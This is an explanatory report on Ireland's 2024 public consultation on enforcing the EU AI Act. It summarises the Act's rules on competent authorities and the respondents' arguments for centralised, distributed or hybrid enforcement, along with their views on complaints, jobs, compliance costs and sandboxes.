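# Ireland's 2024 public consultation on enforcing the EU AI Act

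## What the Department asked, and who answered

In 2024, Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment ("the Department", renamed the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment in 2025) asked the public which Irish bodies should enforce the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The consultation ran from 21 May to 16 July and received 62 submissions. The Department mainly wanted views on whether one authority should enforce the Act across nearly all sectors (a centralised model) or existing regulators should each enforce it in their own sector (a distributed model). Respondents reached no clear consensus, and in March 2025 the government chose the distributed model.

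The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for AI systems on the EU market. EU ministers adopted it on the day the consultation opened, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds firms and public bodies directly, without an Irish statute to repeat its rules. But it leaves most enforcement to national authorities, which each country must name.

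### Risk tiers and competent authorities

The Act's duties depend on how much harm a system could do. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe four tiers. The top tier consists of practices the Act bans, such as detecting employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. High-risk AI systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a lighter duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at generated content. All other systems, about 85% by an estimate from the drafting of the Act, carry no duties.

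Most of the work for national authorities lies in the high-risk tier, which a system can enter by two routes. The first, set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, if those laws require an outside check before sale. Certain medical devices are an example. The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment and credit scoring. A provider (the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers can't make this argument for systems that profile people. A provider that does make it must write down its reasoning and give it to the national authorities on request, so in practice, which systems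 count as high-risk depends partly on someone checking that reasoning.

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must manage risks, keep logs, control data quality and allow for human oversight. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two stages of control, certification before sale and surveillance afterwards. The Act provides for a different type of authority at each stage.

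In the first stage, a notifying authority designates the organisations that assess AI systems but does not assess the systems itself (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It also monitors those organisations, under the European Commission's text of *Article 28*. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale or in use and acts against those that break the rules. It can demand a provider's documentation and training data and, as a last resort, the source code. The Act calls both kinds of authority national competent authorities.

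*Article 70* of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The authorities must act independently and have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. One market surveillance authority must serve as the country's single point of contact. States had to designate the authorities within 12 months of the Act's entry into force, by 2 August 2025.

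Many member states missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's public list named single points of contact for eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and its preamble gives the late establishment of national authorities as one of the reasons. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Department's paper had simplified the original timetable, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*, by giving 36 months for all high-risk systems.

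### What Ireland could decide

The Department explained in its paper that member states have no discretion over how to interpret the provisions that apply to AI systems or to the firms that provide and deploy them. Ireland could not lighten the duties on a start-up or remove recruitment software from the high-risk list, even if respondents asked it to. It also could not enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie many different products, because that is the Commission's job. Ireland could decide only which bodies would enforce the other rules, how many there would be, what resources they would have and how they would work together.

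Article 70 lets a state use one authority or several, according to its "organisational needs", but the European Commission's text of *Article 74* settles part of that choice in advance.

For AI in products under the main group of Annex I laws, the default enforcer is the authority that already polices the product. In Ireland, that would be the Health Products Regulatory Authority for AI in medical devices. Article 74(3) allows a state to name a different body "in appropriate circumstances", provided it ensures coordination with the sector's existing authority.

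Article 74(6) treats finance similarly. The financial supervisor, which in Ireland is the Central Bank, becomes the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that regulated financial firms sell or use, but only if the system is directly connected with a financial service. A bank's credit-scoring model clearly qualifies, while software the bank uses to sift job applicants probably does not. Here too, a state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination.

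Article 74(8) is stricter. It covers high-risk systems used for law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. For these systems, a state must choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions EU law sets for data protection supervisors in policing. There is no general derogation from this rule.

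Article 74 names no default enforcer for several Annex III areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and access to public benefits. Ireland had the most discretion in these areas. A fully centralised model was legally possible, but Ireland would have had to use the derogations for products and finance and create a single body that also satisfied the policing rule. The Act therefore favours a distributed model but does not require one. Under either model, Article 74(10) obliges states to facilitate coordination between market surveillance authorities and other regulators whose laws bear on high-risk systems.

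Article 77 also gives a role to fundamental rights bodies, which are public bodies that already uphold rights such as non-discrimination under EU law. They do not enforce the AI Act. As it stood during the consultation, the European Commission's text of *Article 77* let them obtain the documents that the Act requires for Annex III systems. If those documents were not enough to tell whether someone had broken rights law, they could ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. The 2026 amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows beside the old wording, send requests for documents through the market surveillance authority too. The choice of authority therefore matters more to the rights bodies than it did in 2024, although they keep any separate powers to approach firms directly.

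States had to publish their list of these bodies by 2 November 2024, nine months before the deadline for competent authorities. The consultation paper mentions neither the list nor its deadline, although this was the first designation due. Ireland later named nine bodies, as the Department announced in *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*.

### The four questions

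The Department first asked how the competent authorities should be configured. It described a range of approaches from a centralised model to "a more distributed, sector-based approach" and warned that any choice would probably involve trade-offs. Its example was that a distributed approach might offer better access to sector expertise but make coordination harder. A regulator that has supervised banks or medical devices for decades knows what a faulty system can do in that sector. But several regulators may interpret the same article of the Act differently, and a firm that sells one product into several sectors may have to deal with them all.

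The Department then asked what considerations it should take into account. It did not quite ask respondents to choose a model, and the paper offered no worked-out options, costs or candidate authorities. The paper also left out the defaults in Article 74, so someone who read only the paper could have thought the choice was more open than it was. It did not mention a hybrid model either, in which a central body works with sector regulators, though the wording left room for one. The central body in a hybrid may enforce the Act itself or may only coordinate those who do. The Department's *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation* later restated the question as which regulatory model would best suit implementation. Some respondents had answered in those terms and others had listed considerations, as the original wording invited them to, so any tally of preferences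 is approximate.

The second question concerned overlap with the EU's other digital laws. The Department asked about "potential synergies" with regulations on digital markets, services and infrastructure. These include the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Ireland had already divided enforcement of that Act between the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, which leads, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which covers online marketplaces. The second question is closely tied to the first. If the same firms already answer to existing regulators for their data, platforms and security, there is a case for using those regulators again, and an equally obvious worry about adding to an already crowded regulatory system.

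The Department's third question concerned Ireland's position as a digital economy. In the consultation paper, the Department cited *Harnessing Digital*, the government's digital framework, which aims to make Ireland a "centre of regulatory excellence" in Europe. It also cited Ireland's membership of the D9+ Group, an informal alliance of digital ministers from EU states that regard themselves as frontrunners. It asked how implementation could increase investment and speed up innovation, and what excellence in AI regulation would look like. One concrete duty behind this question is that each state must provide a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which firms test AI systems with a regulator's guidance before launch. In the press release that opened the consultation, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (2024) gave the deadline for this as 24 months after the Act's entry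 into force.

The last question linked the Act to the national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, which considers AI from three perspectives: public trust, economic and societal benefit, and what the paper calls "enablers". The Department asked how implementing the Act could advance each of them while Ireland met its legal obligations. This was the broadest of the four questions, and almost any opinion about AI could answer it. The Department also welcomed views on other matters, and asked respondents to give reasons and, where possible, evidence.

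Only the first question directly addressed the decision the government had to make by August 2025. The third and fourth were about what else Ireland might gain from the Act, largely in terms of investment, innovation and trust. None of the four covered how someone harmed by an AI system should complain, or to whom, although respondents were free to raise it.

### The 62 respondents

Anyone could reply by email until 5pm on 16 July 2024. Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, said in the press release launching the consultation that the aim was "to ensure all voices are heard". The Department treated submissions as public unless the sender marked material as confidential. It later put the paper, the summary report and the submissions online, as its consultation page shows.

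The Department's summary report lists the kinds of respondent but gives no number for most of them. The breakdown below sorts the 62 names in its annex by type.

| Type | Number | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14 | An Post, Brightbeam, Derlinix, Energia, Ergo, Fexco, Genesys, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard, Microsoft, Schneider, Vodafone, Workday |
| Industry groups | 13 | American Chamber of Commerce, Chambers Ireland, Fintech and Payments Association, Ibec, IMRO/Irish Creative Industries Forum, Industry Research and Development Group, Irish Copyright Licensing Agency, Irish Recorded Music Association, ITAG, MedTech Europe/Health Tech Ireland, Scale Ireland, Technology Ireland, Video Games Europe |
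| Private individuals | 8 | Eight named people |
| Regulators and other public bodies | 7 | Central Bank, Coimisiún na Meán, ComReg, Health and Safety Authority, Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, Irish National Accreditation Board, Údarás na Gaeltachta |
| Universities and research bodies | 6 | Adapt, CeADAR, EIT Health, Insight, Trinity College Dublin (Dean of Research), UCD Centre for Digital Policy |
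| Professional bodies | 4 | Chartered Accountants Ireland, CIPD Ireland, Law Society, Society of Actuaries |
| Professional services firms | 3 | EY, KPMG Law, PwC |
| Trade unions | 3 | Financial Services Union, Irish Congress of Trade Unions, SIPTU |
| Civil society organisations | 3 | European Movement, Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Office against Discrimination, Racism and Intolerance |
| Political parties | 1 | Social Democrats |

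Some of these classifications are debatable. An Post, the postal service, is state-owned but operates commercially, so it is counted as a company. The copyright and music licensing bodies are counted as industry groups because they act for rights holders. EIT Health is a network of both companies and universities and could belong in either group. The annex lists one man alongside what may be a business name, Ferrumar, but he is counted among the eight individuals because his surname comes first, as theirs do. The Department had no separate heading for universities or professional bodies.

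The largest discrepancy concerns civil society. The Department counted one "civil society organisation" and did not name it. It probably meant the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, but European Movement, which promotes engagement with the EU, and the anti-discrimination office also fit the usual meaning of the term, which would make three. Either count is small beside the 30 companies, industry groups and professional services firms, which together supplied almost half of the submissions.

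Head counts are a poor measure of opinion here, partly because the respondents overlap. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, Technology Ireland is part of Ibec, and the two individual unions belong to the Irish Congress of Trade Unions. The contributions also vary greatly in length and detail. The Department's collected *Submissions received* opens with several pages from the American Chamber of Commerce that address each question in turn, and soon afterwards includes a private individual's email with one substantive sentence, a worry about jobs. The four regulators were commenting on work they might be given themselves.

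The annex lists neither the Data Protection Commission, an obvious candidate under Article 74(8), nor the Health Products Regulatory Authority, though both were among the bodies with most at stake. They may still have had a say, because the Department was assessing the possible structures with other government departments and public authorities while the public consultation ran. It said in the summary report that those discussions were continuing.

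## One AI regulator or many

The Act's default rules would have given new powers over AI to ComReg, the communications regulator, and to the Health and Safety Authority. Both asked the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment to give those powers to someone else, but the Central Bank asked to keep the role the Act offered it. The reasons they gave in their submissions, which the Department published, cover much of what respondents disagreed about in answering the consultation's first question.

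### The case for a single regulator

ComReg is already the market surveillance authority for radio equipment, which includes consumer goods with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The EU's radio equipment law is one of the product laws in Annex I, so by default ComReg would also police high-risk AI in radio equipment. In its submission, ComReg urged the Department to use the exception in Article 74(3) and name one central authority for AI in all products under the main group of Annex I laws. The same authority would also oversee the Annex III uses for which the Act doesn't specify an enforcer. It could be a new agency or an existing regulator with more staff and powers.

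ComReg argued for a central team partly because it expected to see few cases itself, as it thought few radio devices would contain a high-risk AI safety component. Any experts it hired would have little to do and too little practice to become good at the work, and staff would have to review the procedure for each case. A central team would see cases from every sector and could ask ComReg for help with the radio side. ComReg also feared that several regulators would compete for the same few experts and apply the Act inconsistently to different products. With a single authority, the Commission and other countries' regulators would deal with only one Irish body.

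ComReg mentioned that cases might be common enough to give its experts practice after all. A preliminary Commission paper from June 2024 treated every AI-based security feature in radio equipment as high-risk, whatever the device was for. If that reading holds, ComReg could see many more cases. It still preferred a central authority, but its argument would then rest mostly on consistency and the shortage of staff.

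The Health and Safety Authority, which enforces EU safety law on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment, told the Department more bluntly that its inspectors have neither the qualifications nor the expertise to judge whether AI complies with the Act. It proposed to keep inspecting products and refer any that contain AI to a central body. Both it and ComReg may also have wanted to avoid the extra work, which ComReg called "a very significant departure" for a body like itself. But regulators rarely volunteer that they lack the skills for a job, so the admission is good evidence that the default rules would have given some powers to bodies that weren't ready to use them.

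Fexco, a payments and foreign exchange company, worried that some uses of AI may fall outside every existing regulator's remit and could go unpoliced under a distributed model. This is plausible for uses such as recruitment and education, where the Act names no default enforcer, but the government could prevent it without creating a single regulator by assigning each of those uses to a named body. Fexco also thought the structure was complicated enough already. The EU level alone has an AI Board, an AI Office, an advisory forum and a scientific panel, and Coimisiún na Meán already deals with some AI on online platforms. Fexco wanted Coimisiún na Meán to work with one AI regulator instead of a dozen or so.

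Several respondents pointed to the Data Protection Commission as a precedent. Chartered Accountants Ireland, the accountancy body, said the commission's centralised model had succeeded since 2018 through guidance, supervision and enforcement, and that small firms in particular need one clear point of contact. The consultancy EY also cited data protection as an area that had benefited from a single regulator. Genesys, a customer-service software company, also wanted a "one stop shop" but was more critical of Ireland's record on data protection. It recalled a significant delay in dealing with privacy issues in Ireland, where supervisors could attend only to the big players. It also complained that data protection authorities in different countries interpret the same law differently, a problem that no arrangement within Ireland could solve.

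The data protection precedent also fits Annex III of the Act better than Annex I. Like data protection law, many of the Annex III rules place similar duties on a bank and a hospital. Annex I covers lifts and medical devices, where the safety of the software depends heavily on the machine around it.

EY made a more limited claim, recommending a centralised model for the Act's "initial implementation". Derilinx, a company that runs open-data systems for the public service (the Department's list spells it "Derlinix"), similarly wanted one authority "initially at least", because it expected several to produce conflicting rules. It accepted that Ireland might need a more complicated structure once the country had experience. Neither explained when or how the government would later move powers to sector regulators. That transfer could be awkward once a central body had hired the experts.

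ComReg's single regulator would not have been the only one either, because ComReg excluded AI used by regulated financial firms and AI used in policing, migration and the justice system. It said the Act prescribes an authority for these uses. That is broadly right for policing but too strict for finance, where the Act lets a state choose another body. Fexco and EY did not discuss these exceptions. ComReg's plan could therefore have given the Central Bank what it asked for.

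### The case for sector regulators

The Central Bank limited its case to finance. It argued that the risk of an AI system depends on its context, and that a large body of financial regulation already covers the activities the Act treats as high-risk in that sector. It had some relevant experience. In 2020 it co-chaired the European task force that wrote guidelines on bank lending, which cover parts of credit assessment, and in 2023 it studied how insurers use big data. It also belongs to the EU networks that supervise banks and insurers, so it already had a channel for coordinating with other countries.

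Having existing regulators enforce the Act can spare a firm from answering to two authorities for the same decision. The Central Bank, for example, already supervises how banks decide whom to lend to. If a separate AI regulator examined a bank's credit-scoring model, one authority might demand a change that the other disliked. The Central Bank insisted that coordination between authorities should not affect supervision, because accountability stays with the supervisor.

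It said its experience with the EU's recent financial technology laws offered "somewhat limited" lessons because the AI Act takes a cross-sector approach modelled on product safety. Its argument therefore supports keeping oversight of AI in finance with the financial supervisor, but is little help in deciding whether ComReg or the Health and Safety Authority should regulate AI.

Shona D'Arcy of EIT Health, a health innovation network, also preferred sector regulators, because health technology needs specialist knowledge and more oversight than other fields. D'Arcy feared that a central body would delay applications that pose little risk. D'Arcy's submission is a short email and did not include a reason why a central body would be slower. One obvious possibility is that every sector would share a queue.

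MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology, focused on certification, which comes before market surveillance. The paper it sent through Health Tech Ireland dates from March 2024, before the consultation opened, and was written more for the Commission than for the Irish government. MedTech Europe asked that the notifying authorities for medical devices also oversee the organisations that certify AI in those devices, so that a manufacturer could go through one assessment with one set of documents. The same reasoning would favour the Health Products Regulatory Authority as market surveillance authority, but MedTech Europe did not propose this.

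Erin Khoo, a private individual, argued for using sector regulators throughout. Khoo proposed giving them "significant autonomy", with a light central office that would mostly share information and set high-level policy. Khoo reasoned that regulators who know an industry can adapt to it, while a central authority would impose uniform rules that start-ups cannot afford to follow. Khoo wanted Ireland to do only what EU law required and to become a "freeport for AI".

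Fexco and Chartered Accountants Ireland also wanted to limit the burden on small firms, but reached the opposite conclusion. A start-up that sells only to hospitals would probably gain from a regulator that knows hospitals, while one that sells the same software to hospitals, schools and factories would probably prefer to learn one set of expectations.

### Two meanings of "hybrid"

The American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US companies in Ireland, thought a centralised model would have less sector knowledge and might take a long time to set up, while a distributed one would need more effort to coordinate and to make legally clear. As a compromise, it asked the Department to consider a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a single market surveillance authority and a single notifying authority would each consult sector bodies.

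In this model, the hub would enforce the Act by opening investigations, demanding documents and making the decisions, and the sector bodies would advise it. Legally, that is a centralised model. It is very close to ComReg's proposal, which also wanted the central authority to be able to call on existing regulators for help. Brightbeam, an AI consultancy, favoured a centralised authority too, but wanted it to take its sector advice from business groups. That is riskier, because those groups represent the firms being supervised.

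The business group Ibec also recommended a hybrid and described two possible versions in a footnote. In the first, existing regulators keep their specialist roles while a central AI authority coordinates enforcement, builds expertise, issues guidance and acts as the point of contact. In the second, one body is the only market surveillance authority and assembles teams of legal, technical and sector experts for each case. It might, for example, consult the Data Protection Commission about training data or the Central Bank about a lender.

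The main text of Ibec's submission proposed dividing the work between central experts, who would handle technical matters such as bias and model testing, and sector regulators, who would handle their own fields. That division is hard to maintain when a single case raises both kinds of question. If recruitment software rejects too many older applicants, measuring the pattern is a technical task, but deciding whether an employer can justify it requires knowledge of employment. Ibec's proposal leaves open who would make the final decision.

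Khoo's light central office is also a hub, but it only coordinates. The same is true of the "central governance structure" in an unsigned submission, probably from the Fintech and Payments Association of Ireland, given its place in the file. The submission recommended a sectoral approach because AI changes quickly and each supervisor could build up focused skills, with the central structure passing lessons between them. The energy company Energia suggested "a centralised or federated approach", as if the two were interchangeable. Respondents' labels are therefore a poor guide to what they wanted, and it is more useful to ask which body would take the enforcement decision.

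Coimisiún na Meán did not recommend either a centralised or a distributed model. It said that a centralised model allows more agility and better coordination and reduces competition between regulators for staff, while a distributed model lets authorities build on their existing relationships and sector knowledge. It advised the Department to check how well the Act's risk categories match existing remits, and to consider which regulators have experience of taking on new work quickly. The latter criterion would have favoured Coimisiún na Meán, which had grown from about 40 staff in March 2023 to more than 160 by the time it wrote.

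### One radio device under each model

Suppose a company sells a wireless alarm in Ireland that uses AI software to separate genuine signals from hostile ones, and the software counts as a high-risk safety component. Customers then report that the alarm has begun to ignore genuine signals. ComReg remains responsible for the alarm as radio equipment under every regulatory model, but responsibility for the AI depends on the model.

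| Model | Who investigates the AI and decides | What ComReg does | Authorities the company answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | The central AI regulator | Polices the radio equipment and helps with the AI if asked | Two |
| Distributed | ComReg | Polices the radio equipment and the AI | One |
| Hybrid, with a hub that enforces | The hub | Polices the radio equipment and advises the hub on the AI | Two |
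| Hybrid, with a hub that only coordinates | ComReg | Polices both, with guidance from the hub | One |

With a single AI regulator, this company would answer to two authorities, that regulator and ComReg. If the alarm failed because of an interaction between its radio and its software, the two would have to agree on who orders the repair. The one-stop shop that Genesys hoped for would work better for a firm that sells only software, such as a recruitment tool, and has no product safety regulator.

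The position reverses if the company also puts the same software into a lift and a medical device. Under the distributed model, the Health and Safety Authority and the Health Products Regulatory Authority would each examine it as well, and could reach different conclusions about it. A coordinating hub could warn them that they were about to disagree. An enforcing hub would make one decision, but would still need advice from all three regulators about how the software behaves in each product.

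### Staff, knowledge and shared systems

The shortage of experts was the strongest argument for centralising. ComReg quoted the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated that supervising the Act would take between 1 and 25 full-time staff in each member state. ComReg thought Ireland would need more because so many large technology companies operate there. But even 25 people would be hard to divide among several regulators. According to a table in Ibec's submission, six bodies already enforce the 12 product laws in the main group of Annex I. If they shared the 25 equally, each would have about four, leaving nobody to supervise AI used in recruitment, education or finance. Existing staff could supply some of the expertise that Article 70 requires, but four new staff would struggle to supply the rest.

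Dividing specialists equally among the regulators would be a strange choice, however, because some regulators would have more work for them than others. The Financial Services Union cited a 2023 Commission survey that found financial firms were among the leading users of automated tools. A specialist at the Central Bank would probably be much busier than one at the Commission for Railway Regulation, which oversees cable cars. Scarcity is therefore a much stronger argument for a shared team among regulators with few cases than among those with many.

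Respondents also disagreed about speed. The American Chamber of Commerce and Ibec warned that a central authority could take time to establish, and Ibec added that this might make the EU deadlines hard to meet. ComReg predicted that the distributed model would be slower. None of them offered a timetable. Coimisiún na Meán's growth suggests that a regulator can expand quickly when it has money and a clear remit, but it started with about 40 people and was not recruiting mainly for AI skills. Existing regulators would have had a head start in legal powers and industry contacts, though the Health and Safety Authority said it had no such advantage in AI expertise.

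Respondents disagreed more deeply about whether AI skill or sector knowledge is harder to acquire. ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority assumed a central team could borrow sector knowledge when it needed it. The Central Bank and EIT Health thought knowledge of the setting was essential to judging the risk. Neither side supplied evidence, such as how long it takes to train a lift inspector in machine learning or a data scientist in lift safety.

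An annex to the Central Bank's submission provides some indirect evidence on this question. It lists matters that needed clarification. Some concern finance, such as the overlap with EU rules on banks' technology suppliers, but many would also arise for a regulator of recruitment software. The Central Bank wanted to know what counts as an AI system, how to assess bias and fairness, and what makes an explanation of a decision good enough. It also observed that the Act sets no clear standard for when unequal treatment becomes illegal discrimination. Even the best-prepared sector regulator therefore needed answers that it could not find in its own field, which is a good reason to have a central source of expertise, though not necessarily a central enforcer.

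A central regulator could also have difficulty getting information from sector regulators. The Central Bank holds confidential information about the firms it supervises, and it told the Department that authorities would need legal "gateways" to exchange such material. Without one, a central regulator investigating a bank's credit model could not get the file just by asking for it. ComReg's plan depends on sector regulators helping promptly, so a centralised model would need legislation on information-sharing almost as much as a distributed one.

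The hardest cases involve systems used in several sectors. EY gave the example of technology companies moving into health, and wanted each organisation to have a single designated authority. Assigning powers by how a system is used, instead of by the customer's industry, would solve part of the problem. One employment authority could then oversee a recruitment tool whether a bank, a hospital or a factory bought it. This would not help with software built into different regulated products, like the alarm software in the lift and the medical device.

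Committees and shared guidance can reduce disagreement over those products but not eliminate it. The unsigned fintech submission recommended inter-agency committees and standard protocols, and Khoo accepted some inconsistency in exchange for expertise. Neither proposed letting the central body overrule a sector regulator, and the Central Bank's condition that coordination must not affect supervision appears to rule that out. If ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority read the same article differently, a coordinating hub could only try to persuade one of them to change its reading.

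## What respondents wanted from enforcement under any model

If an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job or a loan, they need to know where to complain, whether the country has one AI regulator or a dozen. Some respondents raised this when answering the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's broader questions. In response to those questions, they also described how they wanted any regulator to behave and what else they wanted from the government.

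### Complaints and public oversight

European Movement Ireland asked for clear and accessible ways to complain or seek redress when an AI system violates someone's rights or causes harm. It also wanted the government to explain people's rights under the Act and to consult citizens about AI in healthcare, education and policing. It did not name a body to hear complaints or say whether redress should include compensation. A complaint may not lead to compensation, because a regulator can make a company fix a system without getting any money for the person it harmed.

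Business groups were wary of wider liability. The American Chamber of Commerce warned that the AI Liability Directive, then a proposed EU law on compensation for harm from AI, might discourage innovation by exposing more firms to claims. Chambers Ireland said that people need access to a remedy, but that providing it should not hinder innovation or investment.

Seven researchers at University College Dublin's Centre for Digital Policy wanted the public to have a role before anyone needs to complain. In *Submission to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment Public Consultation*, Farries, Kwarkye and colleagues (2024) asked the government to include public participation and oversight in the tasks of each competent authority. Ireland must notify the Commission of those tasks, which would put the commitment on record. Unions, community groups and the fundamental rights bodies would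 take part throughout an authority's decisions. The researchers argued that people from many parts of society are more likely to notice harms that build up slowly.

They did not explain who would choose the participants or whether participants could block a decision. Companies would probably want seats too, and they can usually spare more staff for meetings than community groups. Brightbeam, the AI consultancy, separately warned the government about large corporations' undue influence on AI policy.

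Farries and colleagues also proposed an observatory to track how algorithms affect jobs, incomes and economic growth. It could carry out informal audits of high-risk systems, which would give regulators evidence that does not come from the companies. They also proposed a "national AI seal" for systems that meet Irish and European standards. This idea is weaker because they suggested that companies could use the seal to assess their own systems, which gives the public little assurance unless someone else checks the results.

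The same researchers wanted Ireland to study AI's environmental impact, including the energy, water and minerals that its infrastructure consumes, and Ireland could fund this research. They thought the Act relied more on AI's unproven ability to solve environmental problems than on managing the damage. They also wanted communities near AI infrastructure to have a role in regulation. The Act uses the amount of computation as one test of whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and Ireland could not change that test. The researchers thought the amount of computation reflected only part of the environmental impact. Erin Khoo, a private individual who favoured light regulation, criticised the test because computation may be a poor indicator of what a model can do.

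Farries and colleagues wanted authorities to apply the AI Act in line with the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which makes companies disclose their social and environmental effects. Chambers Ireland cited the same directive as an example of the paperwork that already strains firms.

Chambers Ireland was stricter about the state's own use of AI. It said public bodies should assess the risks of any AI tool, plan how to reduce bias and obtain independent verification. Derilinx proposed a public catalogue of the AI systems that public bodies use, similar to registers in Helsinki, Amsterdam and Scotland. It wanted those systems to be "open by default". Derilinx works on the state's open-data portal and could win business from such a catalogue, but the idea has merit because people can't complain about a system if they don't know a public body is using it.

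The payments company Fexco advised the state to publish its risk assessments and start with small, lower-risk projects. Brightbeam also favoured small pilots, but it suggested automating routine work in social welfare, health and law enforcement. Some of those uses would be on the Act's high-risk list.

### Jobs and monitoring at work

The Financial Services Union was worried about job losses and software that monitors staff. It cited government research that put 63% of Irish employment in jobs with relatively high exposure to AI, compared with 60% in advanced economies. In almost half of those jobs, or 30% of all employment, AI could displace workers. In the rest, it is more likely to make them more productive. These figures show how much employment AI might affect and are not a forecast of redundancies.

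The union had also surveyed finance workers in Ireland. More than half did not know whether their employer monitored their work computer or their home one. Six in ten said monitoring showed a lack of trust, and only a quarter trusted how their employer used their data. The union did not report how many people took part.

An AI regulator could deal with some of the monitoring the union described, such as badges that detect emotions, because the Act bans most emotion detection at work. For other monitoring, such as keystroke logging, the union relied on data protection law, which requires employers to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

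Most of the union's other demands lay outside the Act. It wanted protected time for training, discussion of a four-day week and more collective bargaining. It pointed out that Ireland had until 15 November 2024 to implement an EU minimum wage directive that also required a plan to raise collective bargaining coverage towards 80%. A market surveillance authority cannot negotiate redundancy terms or make an employer retrain its staff, so meeting these demands required labour law or agreements with employers.

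Farries and colleagues cited American agreements of this kind that gave Las Vegas casino workers free retraining and protected writers from generative AI. They thought similar agreements could complement the Act. The Act requires employers to notify workers before introducing a high-risk system, but notice alone gives workers no say in whether or how the employer uses it.

CIPD Ireland, the professional body for human resources, complained that public debate about "human-centred" AI rarely considers workplaces. It wanted human control of decisions about recruitment and performance, regular audits for bias, and staff involvement from the start of any AI project. But it also reported its members' fears that testing and security requirements would be too expensive, and warned that very arduous rules would stop employers from using AI at all. Many of those members would run the recruitment software,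 which may explain why CIPD asked for both safeguards and simple rules.

Chambers Ireland suggested that employers who use an AI tool in recruitment could be required to show what they had done to compensate for unlawful bias. That would put the burden of proof on the employer, who can see how the tool works far more easily than a rejected applicant.

### Compliance costs and light enforcement

Chartered Accountants Ireland gave some of the few figures on what the Act might cost a business. Citing the EU's impact assessment, it said firms would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year. A firm that bore both would pay €11,000 to €15,000 in the first year, which is trivial for a bank but could be a serious expense for a company with five employees.

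These figures need some caution because they accompanied the Commission's original proposal, not the final Act, and because the accountants did not separate firms that build AI systems from firms that only use them. The accountants also reported that costs for other systems could be as high, though probably lower. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which imposes no duties for most of those systems. The accountants were probably referring to firms that follow a voluntary code of conduct.

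To reduce the costs, the accountants asked for template policies, grants, affordable expert advice and a public list of high-risk systems by brand and product name. The list would help customers as well as small firms, but it would be hard to compile because a system's category often depends on how it is used. The same text-analysis software might be high-risk when it sorts job applications but create no duties when it sorts invoices.

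The accountants also insisted that enforcement should not go beyond what the Act prescribes. Ibec, the business group, opposed "gold-plating", or adding national rules to EU ones. Chambers Ireland wanted regulation to be "non-interventionist" within the limits of the Act. It also wanted a national AI Lead to help smaller firms adopt AI.

Business groups also agreed that Ireland should open a regulatory sandbox early. Chambers Ireland wanted one "without delay", mainly so that small firms could test ideas. The American Chamber of Commerce wanted several, with grants or tax incentives, and said they should not discriminate by company size. These aims could conflict if places are limited, because a multinational can pay for legal advice that a start-up can get only in the sandbox. Fexco suggested separate sandboxes for health and financial technology, or joint ones with other countries in the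 D9+ group. The Central Bank was already preparing an innovation sandbox for late 2024, which would be open to some AI projects.

Technology companies made more specific requests. Ergo, an Irish IT company, wanted clear time limits for investigations and results that others could reproduce. Genesys, a customer-service software firm, wanted lighter obligations for open-source models, whose code or components are publicly available. It argued that these models are more transparent and prevent the largest companies from dominating the market, but Ireland had no power to grant this request.

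Besides help with compliance, the American Chamber of Commerce and Ibec wanted the law to give regulators duties concerning competitiveness, growth and innovation. Both also expected regulators to manage risks, and the American Chamber of Commerce mentioned the need to balance innovation with fundamental rights. Neither said which of these aims should prevail when they conflict.

Suppose a regulator finds that a recruitment tool unfairly rejects older applicants. It could order the company to withdraw the tool at once or allow three months for repairs. Protecting rights favours withdrawal, since more people would lose opportunities during those three months. A duty to consider economic growth would give the company an argument for more time. The duty might not change the outcome, but it would make a cautious regulator more worried about a legal challenge. If the government adopted such a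 duty, it would be sensible to state that protecting people comes first. Genesys, though a technology company, said rights should remain the Act's underlying objective.

Grace periods raise a similar conflict. The American Chamber of Commerce wanted regulators to issue compliance guidance before any enforcement begins. The energy company Energia pointed to the EU's carbon border charge, which started with a "learning phase" in which importers reported emissions but paid nothing. Khoo wanted long transition periods and exemptions for existing systems. Guidance before enforcement does the public little harm if it comes early. Exempting existing systems is much harder to justify, because they can discriminate as easily as new ones.

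Respondents concerned about rights thought the greater danger was that regulators would do too little. Farries and colleagues cited the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' 2021 criticism that the Data Protection Commission lacked the capacity to enforce existing law. ComReg, the communications regulator, made a commercial argument for strong enforcement, saying that failing to resource regulators could damage Ireland's reputation as a secure place for technology companies.

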